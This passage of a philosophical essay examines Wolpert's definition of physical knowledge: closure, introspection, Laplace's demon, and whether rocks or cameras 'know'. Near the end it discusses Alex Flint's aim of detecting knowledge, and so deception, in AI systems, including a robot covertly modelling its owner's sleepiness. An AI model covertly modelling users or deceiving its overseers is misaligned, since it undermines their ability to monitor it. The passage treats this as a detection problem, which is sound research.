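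The formula for this seems to contain a misprint. It concerns a device that answers "no" to "does Γ equal γ′?" in W, where γ′ is one of the competing values. As printed, this "no" must correctly answer the question about γ, the value the device knows. If the sky is blue throughout W, a "no" about green would have to mean that the sky isn't blue, so no device could know that it is blue. The subscript should be γ′, so that a "no" about green means that the sky isn't green. Wolpert's explanation in words fits this reading.

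With the subscript corrected, the alarm panel knows that the door is locked. But the argument has nothing to do with the word "and". Let A and B be any two yes/no variables such that B is true in every history where A is true. Suppose a device knows A over W under the weaker definition. We can show that it also knows B, by using the same setups for B:

- Every "yes" to "is A true?" is correct throughout U. B is true wherever A is, so the same "yes" is a correct answer to "is B true?"
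- In W, the device correctly answers "no" to "is A false?" A is therefore true in those histories, and so is B, which makes "no" the correct answer to "is B false?" as well.
- The device must also give at least one such "yes" and one such "no" in W. This depends only on its answers, which stay the same.

So under the weaker definition, the device knows everything that follows from A. The thermometer knows that it is above freezing, and also that the number of degrees is even and isn't prime. A chess player who knows the position also knows whether White can force a win. Solaki finds this sort of result unacceptable.

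Omniscience returns only in part, because the device still need not know what follows from two separate things it knows. For example, when the switch is on and the lamp is lit, the machine with the switch and the lamp answers "yes" to "is the switch on?" and to "is it true that if the switch is on, the lamp is lit?" But each "yes" can also occur when the lamp is unlit, so neither can count as a "yes" to "is the lamp lit?"

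Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, distinguishes closure for a single premise from closure for several. Philosophers doubt the second more, because small risks of error in each premise can add up to a large one in the conclusion. The weaker definition also treats the two cases differently, but there closure fails because the machine's answers belong to different histories, not because they carry any risk of error.

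### Knowing that one knows

Wolpert argues that physical knowledge obeys positive introspection, the S5 rule that if an agent knows something, she knows that she knows it. His proof, in Corollary 25, contains a mistake, but a small change to one definition corrects it.

To state the rule, Wolpert has to turn "the device knows E" into an event. He says that a device knows an event E if it knows, over the histories in E, that E is true. Some rule ξ must then assign one setup to "is E true?" and another to "is E false?" Wolpert defines the event "the device knows E", called K here, as the set of all histories in which the device has either of these setups. If several rules would work, K includes the histories with setups from any of them. According to the corollary, a device that knows E also knows K.

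The proof relies on the claim that in every history with one of these setups, E is true exactly when the history is in K. But all these histories are in K by definition, including those in which E is false. Five histories are enough for a counterexample.

| History | Setup | E | Answer | In K? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Is E true?" | true | yes | in |
| b | "Is E true?" | false | no | in |
| c | "Is E false?" | true | no | in |
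| d | "Is E false?" | false | yes | in |
| e | idle | false | no | out |

The device knows E. It answers both questions correctly. In a and c, the histories where E is true, it answers "yes" to "is E true?" and "no" to "is E false?" No other choice of setups would work, so K consists of a, b, c and d.

To know K, the device would need a setup under which it answers "yes" whenever the history is in K. But it answers "no" in b and in c, so neither question will do. The idle setup never occurs in K, so it can't provide the "yes" that clause (ii) requires there. The device therefore knows E without knowing K, and the corollary is false. (The idle history is in the example because K would otherwise be the whole of U, and a statement that is always true is not a variable.)

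Wolpert's proof fails because K includes b and d. E is false in those histories, so the device can't know there that E is true. If we remove from K every history in which E is false, the proof works. Whenever the device has one of the two setups, the history is then in the smaller set exactly when E is true, so every correct answer about E is also a correct answer about whether the device knows E, and positive introspection holds.

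Under the repaired rule, a thermometer that knows it is ten degrees also knows that it knows this, even if no part of it represents the thermometer itself. This is because the setting for "is it ten degrees?" can also count as the setting for "do I know that it is ten degrees?"

Negative introspection is the rule that an agent who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't. Wolpert leaves it open whether the rule holds for physical knowledge, because it isn't clear which event "the device does not know E" should be. He also says that the rule cannot hold in Aumann's model, but this is wrong if the agent's information divides U into groups, as he assumes. Suppose Alice doesn't know E in history u. Then her group A(u) contains a history outside E. A(u) is also her group in every other history it contains, so she doesn't know E in any of them, and therefore she knows that she doesn't know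 it. For example, when the die shows 4, the woman doesn't know that it shows 4. She wouldn't know this if it showed 2 or 6 either, so she knows that she doesn't know it.

### Whether losing closure is a gain

Epistemologists also reject the idea that people know every consequence of what they know, so they argue about more careful versions of closure. In the version Hawthorne defends, if someone knows P, competently deduces Q from it, and comes to believe Q on that basis while still knowing P, they know Q as a result. If knowledge means physical knowledge, the woman with the thermometer is a counterexample, because she deduces her conclusion correctly but does not know it under Definition 11.

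Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, argues that we shouldn't expect even a careful version of closure to hold without exception. Tom can regret drinking three martinis without regretting that he drank something, although he knows that the one implies the other. Dretske asks why knowing should be different. He also points out that a way of finding out P is often not a way of finding out what follows from P. A guest at a wine tasting can see that there is wine left in the bottle, but she can't see that the liquid isn't coloured water. If she knows that it isn't, she knows from having tasted it. Dretske admits that this doesn't refute closure, because the guest might still need to know from some other source that the liquid isn't coloured water, but he thinks it makes the failure of closure easier to accept.

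Dretske's main argument concerns scepticism. Someone looking at her hands can't tell by looking that she isn't a handless brain in a vat, fed the same experiences by a machine. If she has no other way to know this, closure implies that she doesn't know she has hands. Dretske would rather give up closure than deny that she knows she has hands. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nozick's reply to the sceptic in the same terms. If she had no hands, she would probably have lost them in an accident, and then she wouldn't believe that she had them. Her belief that she has hands therefore meets Nozick's third condition, but her belief that she isn't a brain in a vat doesn't, because she would still believe that if she were one.

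Wolpert gives up closure, but his account doesn't allow this reply. Suppose U contains histories in which she is a brain in a vat. In those histories she wrongly answers "yes" to "do I have hands?", so by clause (i) she doesn't know that she has hands, even in histories where she has them. If we leave the vat histories out of U, she can know that she has hands. But "I am not a brain in a vat" is then true in every history, so she can neither know it nor fail to know it.

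Closure fails differently in Dretske's theory and under Definition 11. In Dretske's examples, someone would wrongly say "yes" in a far-fetched situation, but he still counts her as knowing. Definition 11 allows no wrong "yes" anywhere in U. The problem with the thermometer is its "no" at five degrees, which is correct about ten degrees but would be wrong about freezing. That kind of failure doesn't help against the sceptic.

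Kripke argued against Nozick's theory with this example. Suppose none of the barn façades in Henry's district is red, though Henry doesn't know this. He sees a red barn. If it weren't a red barn, he wouldn't believe it was one. But if it weren't a barn, it might be a white façade, and he would still believe it was a barn. By Nozick's third condition, Henry knows it is a red barn but doesn't know it is a barn.

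Alspector-Kelly calls this result embarrassing and discusses a reply based on Nozick's requirement that we keep the method fixed. According to the reply, if Henry infers "it's a barn" from "it's a red barn", he knows both things, because he wouldn't make this inference in front of a white façade. Alspector-Kelly objects that the façades were supposed to prevent Henry from knowing that it is a barn, and that it shouldn't matter that none of them happens to be red.

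Definition 11 also produces Kripke's result, and the reply doesn't help. (This application is unpublished.) Let U contain red barns, white barns and white façades. Henry can always answer "is it a red barn?" correctly. But white barns and white façades look the same to him, so he gives the same answer to "is it a barn?" for both and is wrong about one of them. When he looks at a red barn, he therefore knows that it is a red barn but doesn't know that it is a barn. If U contains no white barns, "barn" and "red barn" are equivalent, and he knows both. So adding a white barn elsewhere in the district stops Henry from knowing that the red building in front of him is a barn.

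Keith DeRose used the name "abominable conjunctions" for statements like someone's claim that she knows she has hands but doesn't know that she isn't a handless brain in a vat. Dretske agrees that nobody would say this, but he thinks it could still be true. He compares it to "the refrigerator is empty but has lots of things in it", which is true of a refrigerator that contains only air, because air is made of many molecules. The sentence sounds absurd because nobody expects to count molecules as things. Hawthorne replies that when someone deduces Q from something she knows, we believe that she knows Q, and don't merely avoid saying that she doesn't. He argues that rules about what is appropriate to say can't explain this belief.

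Alspector-Kelly gives opponents of closure a better example. A couple read on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While the wife gets coffee, the husband asks at the ticket office whether the timetable has changed and learns that it hasn't. He can then say, without sounding very odd, that she knows when the train leaves but doesn't know that the timetable hasn't changed.

Neither defence works for "she knows that it is ten degrees, but not that it is above freezing". That it is freezing is an ordinary possibility, which people normally take into account. And she can work out by herself that ten degrees is above freezing, so there is nothing for someone else to have checked for her, the way the husband checked the timetable.

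Hawthorne also argues that giving up closure means giving up more than it first appears. "The glass is full of wine" is equivalent to "the glass is full of wine, and it is not full of something else that is coloured like wine". Suppose that anyone who knows a statement can know whatever she recognises as equivalent to it, and that anyone who knows "P and Q" can come to know Q by deduction. The guest at the tasting could then come to know, from what she sees, that the glass doesn't contain coloured water. Dretske denies that she can know this, so he has to give up one of the two principles, and Hawthorne thinks it would have to be the second. According to Alspector-Kelly, Dretske originally accepted both, which made his theory inconsistent.

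Wolpert's definition has no such inconsistency, because it keeps equivalence and gives up the step from knowing "P and Q" to knowing Q. But this is the drawback Hawthorne describes, and the definition has it even for the alarm panel, where scepticism is not a concern.

The loss of closure does little harm when we apply the definition to a panel or a thermometer, since neither deduces anything, but the definition gives the wrong results for people who do. Someone who has deduced from a reading of ten degrees that it is above freezing should count as knowing this, but someone who has the reading and would answer wrongly about freezing should not. Under Definition 11, neither person knows it is above freezing. Under the weaker definition, both do, because the setup for "is it ten degrees?" can be used in place of a question about freezing that the second person would get wrong.

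We could separate the two people by keeping the weaker definition and fixing which question each setup asks, instead of leaving this to ξ. This proposal is not published either. The woman who deduced the answer would then know that it is above freezing if, in W, she asks herself both whether it is and whether it isn't, and answers correctly. Her mistake at five degrees would no longer matter, because it would be a wrong "no" outside W. Someone who never asked about freezing, or who answered wrongly at ten degrees, would not know.

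For this to work with the primes too, we would have to distinguish questions by their wording. "Is the product 143?" and "are the factors 11 and 13?" would then be different questions, even though they have the same correct answer in every history, and an agent could know the product but get the question about its factors wrong. Definition 11 doesn't distinguish them, because it identifies a question only by the histories in which "yes" is the correct answer.

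## Facts that no system can know

Wolpert's limits on knowledge rest on weak inference. By clause (i), a device that knows a variable's value also weakly infers the variable, so it can't know the value of a variable it can't weakly infer. The laxity of weak inference strengthens these limits, because a device that fails this standard also fails every stricter one.

The argument doesn't apply to accounts of knowledge that lack clause (i). On Goldman's account, for example, Oscar can know that a dachshund is a dog despite his mistakes about wolves.

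### A system's own answer

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the entire future. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Wolpert's "first demon theorem" is that no device infers every variable.

To prove it, let the variable be the device's own answer, Y. The device then needs a setup under which it always correctly answers "is your answer no?" If it says "yes", its answer isn't "no", so it is wrong. If it says "no", its answer is "no", so it should have said "yes". In symbols, a correct answer requires Y(u) = δ₋₁(Y(u)) = −Y(u), and neither 1 nor −1 equals its own negative.

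Whatever a device answers is the wrong answer to "is your answer no?", even if the device doesn't understand that question. Bob may be asking whether the sky is blue, but his answer is still wrong for the question about himself, so no rule ξ can give a setup that makes it correct. Corollary 22 applies this to physical knowledge, showing that for every device there is a variable whose value it doesn't know over any set of histories. So the thermometer from the previous section cannot know that it is showing "yes", although it can know that it knows it is ten degrees.

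The unknowable fact can also be about something else. Suppose a demon is asked at eleven o'clock whether a lamp will be lit at noon, and the lamp will be lit if and only if the demon answers "no". The demon's answer will always be wrong. Wolpert makes the same argument without a lamp. In a deterministic universe, only some states of the world at noon follow from a "yes" at eleven. He asks the demon whether the world at noon will be in a state that doesn't follow from a "yes", and the correct answer is again the opposite of what the demon says. Faster computers don't help, and neither does writing the correct answer into the demon's program.

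Laplace might build a second demon for the questions the first can't answer, then a third, and appoint an overseer to choose which of them answers. Wolpert replies that the whole team is then a single device with a single answer, which it can't infer.

### Two systems that ask about each other

A second demon may still be able to infer what the first one answers. The second demon theorem is that at most one of two demons can infer the other's answers if the two are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other.

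Suppose Bob and Alice could each infer the other's answer. Bob would have a setup for "is Alice's answer yes?", and Alice would have one for "is Bob's answer no?" Because we can arrange the two setups independently, some history contains both. In that history there are four possible combinations of answers.

| Bob: "is Alice's answer yes?" | Alice: "is Bob's answer no?" | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|
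| yes | yes | Bob |
| yes | no | Alice |
| no | yes | Alice |
| no | no | Bob |

Bob is right only when the two answers are the same, and Alice is right only when they differ, so they can never both be right. At most one of them can therefore infer the other's answer.

Wolpert illustrated the theorem with a grid in which every square holds a purple and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup is a row, and its answer is the direction of the purple particle. The yellow device's setup is a column, and its answer is the direction of the yellow particle. To infer the yellow device, the purple device needs one row in which the two particles always point the same way and another in which they always point opposite ways. To infer the purple device, the yellow device needs two such columns. But every row crosses every column, so in the square where the "same" row meets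 the "opposite" column, the particles would have to point both the same way and opposite ways, which is impossible.

At least one of two distinguishable devices never knows the other's answer, whatever scope we choose (Corollary 23). Suppose Alice knows Bob's answer over some set of histories where it is constant, and their answers are neither always the same nor always opposite. Then there are at least three different yes/no variables whose values Bob never knows, including his own answer and hers (Corollary 24).

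Wolpert suggests we could call a device free, in a limited sense, if the setups of other devices don't restrict its own. Two free devices then can't predict each other with guaranteed accuracy.

He also counts the same computer at two different times as two devices, so Bob at eleven and Bob at noon are separate devices. Suppose Bob at noon can always say what he answered at eleven, and any question at eleven can be followed by any question at noon. Then Bob at eleven can't always say what he will answer at noon.

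The second limit, unlike the first, depends on the full strength of clause (i). This comparison is not a published result. Under the weaker definition from the previous section, a "yes" about the known value must be correct everywhere, but a "no" outside W may be wrong. With five histories, Bob and Alice can then know each other's answers, even though every pair of questions can occur.

| History | Bob asks | Alice asks | Bob's answer | Alice's answer |
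|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Is hers yes?" | "Is his yes?" | yes | yes |
| b | "Is hers no?" | "Is his no?" | no | yes |
| c | "Is hers no?" | "Is his no?" | yes | no |
| d | "Is hers yes?" | "Is his no?" | no | no |
| e | "Is hers no?" | "Is his yes?" | no | no |

Bob knows that Alice's answer is "yes" over a and b, the histories in which her answer is "yes". His only mistake is the "no" in e, which is outside that scope. Alice likewise knows that Bob's answer is "yes" over a and c, and her only mistake is in d. The first limit still holds, because to know his own answer Bob would have to answer "is your answer no?" correctly within W, and he can't answer it correctly in any history.

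### What the two theorems leave open

According to Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, there are quantities that no inference device inside a universe can ascertain. This is a stronger result than the first theorem, which establishes that each device has some variable it can't infer. That variable may differ between devices, and Wolpert also shows that for any given variable we can define a device that infers it.

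We can often define a system that knows the fact, too. Suppose Bob says "yes" in at least two histories and "no" in at least two. Let Alice ask "did Bob say yes?" in one history where he says "yes" and one where he says "no", ask "did Bob say no?" in the rest, and always answer correctly. Each question then occurs with both of his answers, so by the theorem about independent questions in the section on Definition 11, she knows what he said. This shows only that a suitable pair of functions exists, not that the universe contains a person or machine that matches it.

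Mutual inference is also possible if the setups are linked. Suppose an interviewer always asks Bob and Alice the same question at the same time, either "is the other's answer yes?" or "is the other's answer no?" If their answers always match on the first question and always differ on the second, both are right every time. The conflict in the table of four combinations never arises, because the interviewer never asks Bob one question and Alice the other.

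### Almost always right

Both theorems are about guaranteed correctness. Wolpert also considered histories with probabilities, and measured how often a device is right by its covariance accuracy. This is 1 if the device is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance. A device's accuracy about its own answer is still 0, since it is always right about "is it yes?" and always wrong about "is it no?" But Wolpert says the second theorem becomes "barely true".

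He constructed two devices that can have any pair of setups and still infer each other almost perfectly. With one choice of numbers, his example works like this:

| Bob asks | Alice asks | Probability | Their answers | Who is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is hers yes?" | "Is his yes?" | 94% | the same | nobody |
| "Is hers yes?" | "Is his no?" | 2% | opposite | Bob |
| "Is hers no?" | "Is his yes?" | 2% | opposite | Alice |
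| "Is hers no?" | "Is his no?" | 2% | opposite | nobody |

Each has an accuracy of about 0.98. Distinguishability requires the conflicting pairs of questions to occur, but we can bring both accuracies as close to 1 as we like by making those pairs rare enough.

Wolpert recovers a limit by requiring the setups to be statistically independent, so that learning Bob's question doesn't change the probabilities of Alice's. If each device has two setups and they are equally likely, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4.

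A short argument, different from his, shows why. In half of all cases their questions conflict, and exactly one of them is right. In the other half, both can be right. So at most three quarters of all their answers are right. Accuracy here is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the two accuracies add up to at most 1. Their product therefore can't exceed 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 when both accuracies are 1/2, so that each device is right three times out of four. If Bob is always right about Alice, she does no better than chance about him.

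The even split matters as much as the independence. If Bob and Alice each independently ask "is the other's answer no?" only 2 per cent of the time, and their answers follow the pattern in the last table, each again has an accuracy of 0.98. Wolpert's general formula covers uneven splits and allows this.

### Whether Laplace was wrong

Wolpert concluded that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", because even if the universe were a giant clock, nobody inside it could reliably predict everything. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that this had always seemed obvious to him and that he doubted Laplace would have denied it.

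Philosophers have discussed a similar puzzle, the "paradox of predictability", since the 1960s. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a version in which a predictor has to write down whether a woman will choose 0 or 1. She sees what it has written and always chooses the other number. The predictor is therefore wrong whatever it writes, even if the universe is deterministic and the predictor has unlimited information and computing power. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) points out that a simple box could replace the woman, flashing red when someone feeds it the prediction "green" and green when they feed it "red". It also describes a more direct case, essentially Wolpert's question, in which someone asks an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no".

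Rummens and Cuypers think the paradox affects only predictors inside the universe. A demon outside the universe could calculate that the predictor will write 0 and that the woman will then choose 1. The demon's own prediction is not an event in the universe, so nothing in the universe can react to it. Ismael adds that Laplace's intellect had to know the state of everything, and argues that no part of the universe could have this information.

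A demon inside the universe can also keep its prediction to itself. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) explains that the demon may have worked out that the woman will choose 1 and stored this result in its memory. The stored prediction is a physical state and is correct, but the demon can't reveal it without making it false.

Wolpert can accept the point about the outside demon, because his theorems apply only to devices whose answers are part of the history. If we added the demon's answers to the histories, the demon could not infer its own answer, but it could still be right about everything in the original universe. Rummens himself doubts that the idea of an outside predictor is clear enough to keep, since nobody can say what powers it is supposed to have.

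Wolpert has a better reply to the suggestion that the demon could keep quiet. In his framework, an answer can be a state of memory that nobody else ever sees. If we take the stored prediction as the demon's answer, the demon can be right about the woman, but it can't infer what it has stored. In a deterministic universe, what it has stored also affects the state of the world at noon, so there is still something about the future that it can't reliably predict. Wolpert's first theorem requires only the demon, unlike the paradox of predictability, which also requires someone who defies the prediction.

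It is less clear that the demon is ignorant of anything. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that their predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Everyone can then work out that the woman will choose 1, and Rummens and Cuypers say this includes the predictor. In the ordinary sense, it knows what she will do. But if what it writes counts as its answer, it doesn't know this under Definition 11, because it can't write 1 without making her choose 0. We have to call this a limit on its knowledge only if we already accept that knowing a fact requires being able to give the right answer about it.

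## Whether a rock or a camera would count as knowing

A rock on the moon is hot in sunlight and cold in shadow. Wolpert points out that in the possible-worlds model we could say the rock knows whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature divides the possible histories into suitable groups. He thinks his own account avoids this result. He argues that anyone who knows something can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it, at least implicitly, and a rock can't answer questions.

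Definition 11 requires only a setup and an answer, though, and even a thermometer can satisfy it. So we have to check whether any features of the rock could play these two parts. (The check below is not a published result, and neither are the later applications of Definition 11 in this section.)

### The rock's answers

Let Γ be 1 when the rock is in sunlight and −1 when it is in shadow, and suppose that in every history in U the rock has had time to heat up or cool down. The obvious choice is to treat "hot" as "yes" and "cold" as "no". The rock then doesn't count as knowing whether it is in sunlight, as Wolpert would want. To count, it would need a setup under which its temperature correctly answers "is it in shadow?", but it would be hot ("yes") in sunlight and cold ("no") in shadow, and both answers are wrong.

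A less obvious choice of X and Y succeeds. Suppose the rock has a speck on its surface that is pale in some histories and dark in others, and that either colour can occur in sunlight or in shadow. Let X be 1 when the speck is pale and −1 when it is dark. We treat pale as the question "is it in sunlight?" and dark as the question "is it in shadow?" Let the answer be Y = X·Γ, which we can work out from the rock alone because the speck gives us X and the rock's temperature gives us Γ. The answer is "yes" if the rock is hot and the speck is pale, or if the rock is cold and the speck is dark.

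| | Pale speck: "is it in sunlight?" | Dark speck: "is it in shadow?" |
|---|---|---|
| In sunlight (hot) | yes (1) | no (−1) |
| In shadow (cold) | no (−1) | yes (1) |

All four answers are correct, so clause (i) holds. Let W be the histories in the top row. In W, the rock's answer is "yes" for sunlight and "no" for shadow, which satisfies clauses (ii) and (iii). Under Definition 11, the rock therefore knows that it is in sunlight.

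We could require that every question can arise whatever the truth is. This would exclude the idle machine, which also passed when it shouldn't have, but it wouldn't exclude the rock, because the speck's colour has nothing to do with the light. Fixing in advance which question goes with each setup doesn't help either, since we have already done that.

The same method works for any fact that the rock's state records. Suppose this state determines the value of Γ in every history. Suppose also that the rock has a spare feature with one state for each value of Γ, and that any of these states can occur whatever the value of Γ is. We treat each state of the feature as a question about one value, and the answer is "yes" when the rock's state records that value. All three clauses then hold, so for an object with such a feature, knowing a fact amounts to little more than recording it.

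Even the trace is unnecessary if Y may depend on things outside the rock. Let Γ be whether it is raining in Greenwich, and keep Y = X·Γ. The speck and the weather in Greenwich then form a device that knows whether it is raining there, because the definition doesn't require X and Y to describe a single object.

### A camera and its owner's sleepiness

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) asks what it means physically for knowledge to accumulate in a region of a closed system. He argues that knowledge is more than a resemblance between map and territory, and more than mutual information, which Shannon's theory measures. He also reviewed Wolpert's paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

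One of Flint's examples in the review is a robot vacuum cleaner with a laser. Its program can check whether the nearest obstacle is up to one inch away, one to three inches, three to ten, or more than ten. If we take the last check as the question and its result as the answer, the robot weakly infers the distance, which agrees with common sense.

Flint is more interested in what the robot shouldn't know. If it were tracking whether he was sleepy or alert, he would want to switch it off and find out why. Images from a camera on the robot would almost certainly contain information about how sleepy he was, but he would worry only if the robot was modelling his state of mind. So he needs a definition that separates modelling from recording, and he tests weak inference on an ordinary video camera that stores the last ten seconds of footage.

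Suppose Flint's sleepiness and the brightness of the top left pixel in the noon image are both measured from 0 to 255. Flint treats a brightness of 97, for example, as the question "is the sleepiness level exactly 97?" He then imagines a function Z, somewhere outside the universe, that gives his exact sleepiness level for any image of him. The camera's answer is "yes" if the pixel's brightness equals the level that Z gives, and "no" otherwise. The answer is always right by this definition, so the camera weakly infers how sleepy he is.

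Flint gives two reasons why this goes wrong. The answer function reads the same pixel as the question function, so a single rule can answer all 256 questions. The answer function also contains a model of how faces look when people are sleepy, which is the kind of thing he wanted to find inside the camera.

The camera also satisfies Definition 11, under a mild assumption. Suppose the corner of the image shows a poster that could have had any shade, regardless of how sleepy Flint was. Suppose also that his level is 97, and let W be the set of all histories in which it is 97. In some of these histories the pixel's brightness is 97, and the answer is "yes". For each of the other 255 levels, the pixel has that brightness in some histories in W, and the answer is "no". Clause (i) holds because Z is never wrong. So the camera knows that the level is 97.

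We can do the same with Wolpert's encrypted video of a falling tree, from which his scientist can learn nothing. If Y decrypts the video and checks it for the tree, and some spare feature of the recording supplies the question, the recording itself counts as knowing that the tree fell.

Flint didn't think any of Wolpert's stronger definitions would help. He was right that physical knowledge doesn't, but he described it inaccurately. He summarized it as weak inference plus the requirement that each possible question receive a "yes" in at least one universe and a "no" in at least one. Clauses (ii) and (iii) require only one answer to each question, and they require it within W, which his summary leaves out.

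The difference can change who counts as knowing. Bob, who asked about green and red only under a blue sky, knows by Definition 11 that the sky is blue, but he never answers "yes" about green, so he would not know it by Flint's version. The mistake is understandable, because Wolpert's own informal description also requires a "yes" about every value. Flint was 85 per cent confident that he had represented the paper faithfully. His objection still holds after the correction, because the camera meets both versions.

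### Knowledge and recorded information

Flint's diagnosis applies to other definitions besides Wolpert's. He compares a system that only records data with one that also builds a model from the same data. We would often say that the second system contains knowledge and the first doesn't. But the only difference between them is computation, which almost always loses some of the information in the data. Under a definition that ignores how much computation has taken place, either both systems contain knowledge or neither does, and he thinks both results are wrong.

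Measuring information can't solve Flint's problem. The camera's footage contains more information about his face than a stored note reading "sleepiness: 97", but the note is more worrying because a machine can act on it at once. He thinks that merely recording data doesn't give a part of a system any special influence over the rest.

Definition 11 places no limit on computation, because Y can be any function of the history, however hard it is to compute. A device that knows the product of two primes also knows the factors, but in that case the extra work lies in ξ and is easy. To ask whether the factors are 11 and 13, one multiplies them and asks whether the product is 143. So to count as knowing the factors, the device only has to recognise the right ones when someone proposes them, not find them. We can't defend the camera this way, because reading a face is still hard after someone proposes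 a level.

Flint conceded that none of this counts against Wolpert's impossibility results, which need only a necessary condition for knowing. But Flint wants to detect deception in intelligent systems, and for that he needs a sufficient condition, because a test that counts every camera as knowing would constantly raise false alarms.

### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. If he was right, and having a mind only requires implementing the right automaton, then rocks have minds.

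Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it. Take seven successive minutes, and let s₁ to s₇ be the ranges of states that the rock passes through in each. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Let "the rock is in A" mean that it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "the rock is in B" mean that it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires. We can match it to any other automaton by grouping its states differently.

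Chalmers objects that the rock only happens to follow the sequence. To implement the automaton, it would have to move from A to B however it came to be in A, even if a passing cloud had changed its temperature. It would also have to follow the rules for states the automaton could have been in but wasn't. He doesn't object to the odd grouping of states, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

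Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the particular sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. This doesn't create a new problem for Wolpert, because a single history contains only one question and one answer. His definition already meets Chalmers's demand by requiring correct answers in every history with the relevant setup. The lunar rock still satisfies the definition, because its temperature would have been different in the shade.

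It therefore has more in common with a second kind of example, which Chalmers constructed as an objection to his own first reply. He gives a system a dial, which is a part that stays in whatever state it is put in, such as a mark on a rock, and a memory that records every input it receives. Such a system implements every automaton that would respond to the same inputs with the same outputs. For example, an automaton might test whether each number it receives is prime and then print zero regardless. A machine that prints zero without calculating anything also implements this automaton if it has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs. The rule that matches the machine to the automaton uses the list to calculate what state the prime-testing automaton would be in.

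Flint's camera has the same parts. The footage is the memory, the pixel is the dial, and Z does the calculation that the camera doesn't. Chalmers mentions people who carry a video camera and a dial in their pockets.

Chalmers's solution was to consider automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of component states. To satisfy all these rules merely by storing information, a memory would need every component to keep a record of all the others. With three components, the memory would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps.

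That solution doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on a complicated automaton having many parts that must interact in the right way, and Wolpert's device has only a setup and a single yes-or-no answer. We can still borrow the idea that the parts should be in separate places.

### Restricting the questions and answers

Flint proposes measuring the circuit complexity of Y, the number of elementary logical operations needed to work out the answer from the system's physical state. For the camera, this number is large because Y has to get the answer from an image of a face. If a computer then processes the image and stores "97", Y only has to compare two numbers. Flint suggests that knowledge accumulates in a system as the simplest Y needed to find the answers in it becomes simpler.

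Similarly, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues that by Putnam's reasoning even a list of consecutive whole numbers would implement any computer program, with each number standing for one step of the run. The rule connecting the numbers to the steps would only be a list of the steps. The essay argues that not every such rule has to do the whole computation, so we can still distinguish a system that computes something from one whose interpreter does all the computing.

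A limit on complexity would exclude the camera but not the lunar rock. Once we know whether the rock is hot and whether its speck is pale, we can get the answer in a single operation. The answer is "yes" if both are true or both are false, and "no" otherwise. Reading a thermometer with two settings takes about as much work.

We can exclude the rock by requiring the question and the answer to be in different places. Suppose the answer depends only on a part of the rock that doesn't include the speck, and the speck can be pale or dark whatever the state of that part and whatever the light. In a history with sunlight and a pale speck, the answer must be "yes". In another history, the light and the answering part are the same but the speck is dark, so the answer is still "yes" but is now wrong. The rock therefore doesn't count as knowing, and neither does the camera if the rest of its image is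 equally independent of the pixel.

But the rest may not be independent. If the answering part contains a second speck that always matches the first, Y can use the second instead. In the camera, Y could use a neighbouring pixel that shows the same poster.

We can exclude these copies with a causal condition requiring that changing the question would change the answer whenever the correct answer is different. If someone painted the first speck dark, the second would stay pale, so the specks fail this condition. A thermometer's display does respond when someone changes the setting. Wolpert's framework would need an addition to state the condition, because it has functions of histories but doesn't represent interventions. The condition would still allow him to cover observation, memory, prediction and control, since in each case the answer should depend on the question in this way. Requiring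 the *variable* to cause the answer would be too strict, because clouds at noon can't cause a forecast at eleven.

Requiring separate places and a causal link still does not exclude the camera. Suppose Flint stands in front of his camera and asks aloud, "Is my sleepiness level 97?" The question is in his mind, the recording is in the camera, and asking about another level would have changed the recording. A sufficiently elaborate Y could extract the question from the soundtrack and his sleepiness from the picture, then compare them. The camera would pass again, although it has only recorded what happened. We also need the limit on complexity to exclude it.

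Together the three conditions give sensible results for these examples. The rock fails because its question and answer aren't separate, and the camera fails because its answer takes too much work to extract. The thermometer passes, and so does a computer that estimates someone's sleepiness and compares it with the level in the question.

The conditions are harder to apply to people. Bob's answer may be a pattern across millions of neurons, some of which may also represent his question, so a strict rule that the question and answer must be in separate places could exclude him. Chalmers admitted that his rule might similarly be too strict, because a computer can keep moving a stored value from one part of its memory to another. Reading a "yes" from Bob's brain could also take far more operations than reading sleepiness from a face. It would be fairer to compare the work of extracting the answer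 from the system with the work of computing it from the data the system received. But we would then need a standard way to describe both, and we would have to decide how much work a system must save before we say it knows.

Circuit complexity also measures how hard it is to compute an answer, not how hard it is to discover the right function. If a machine works out that the level is 97 and stores it in encrypted form, Y can contain the key and recover the number with fairly little computation, though an investigator without the key might never find it. Counting this as knowledge is right for Flint's purposes, since the machine has done the modelling he is worried about, but he could fail to find knowledge that exists under the definition.

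None of these restrictions would weaken the limits on knowledge, so Wolpert could keep his broad definition for proving those limits and use a narrower one to decide whether a system knows something.

### What a language model would have to get right

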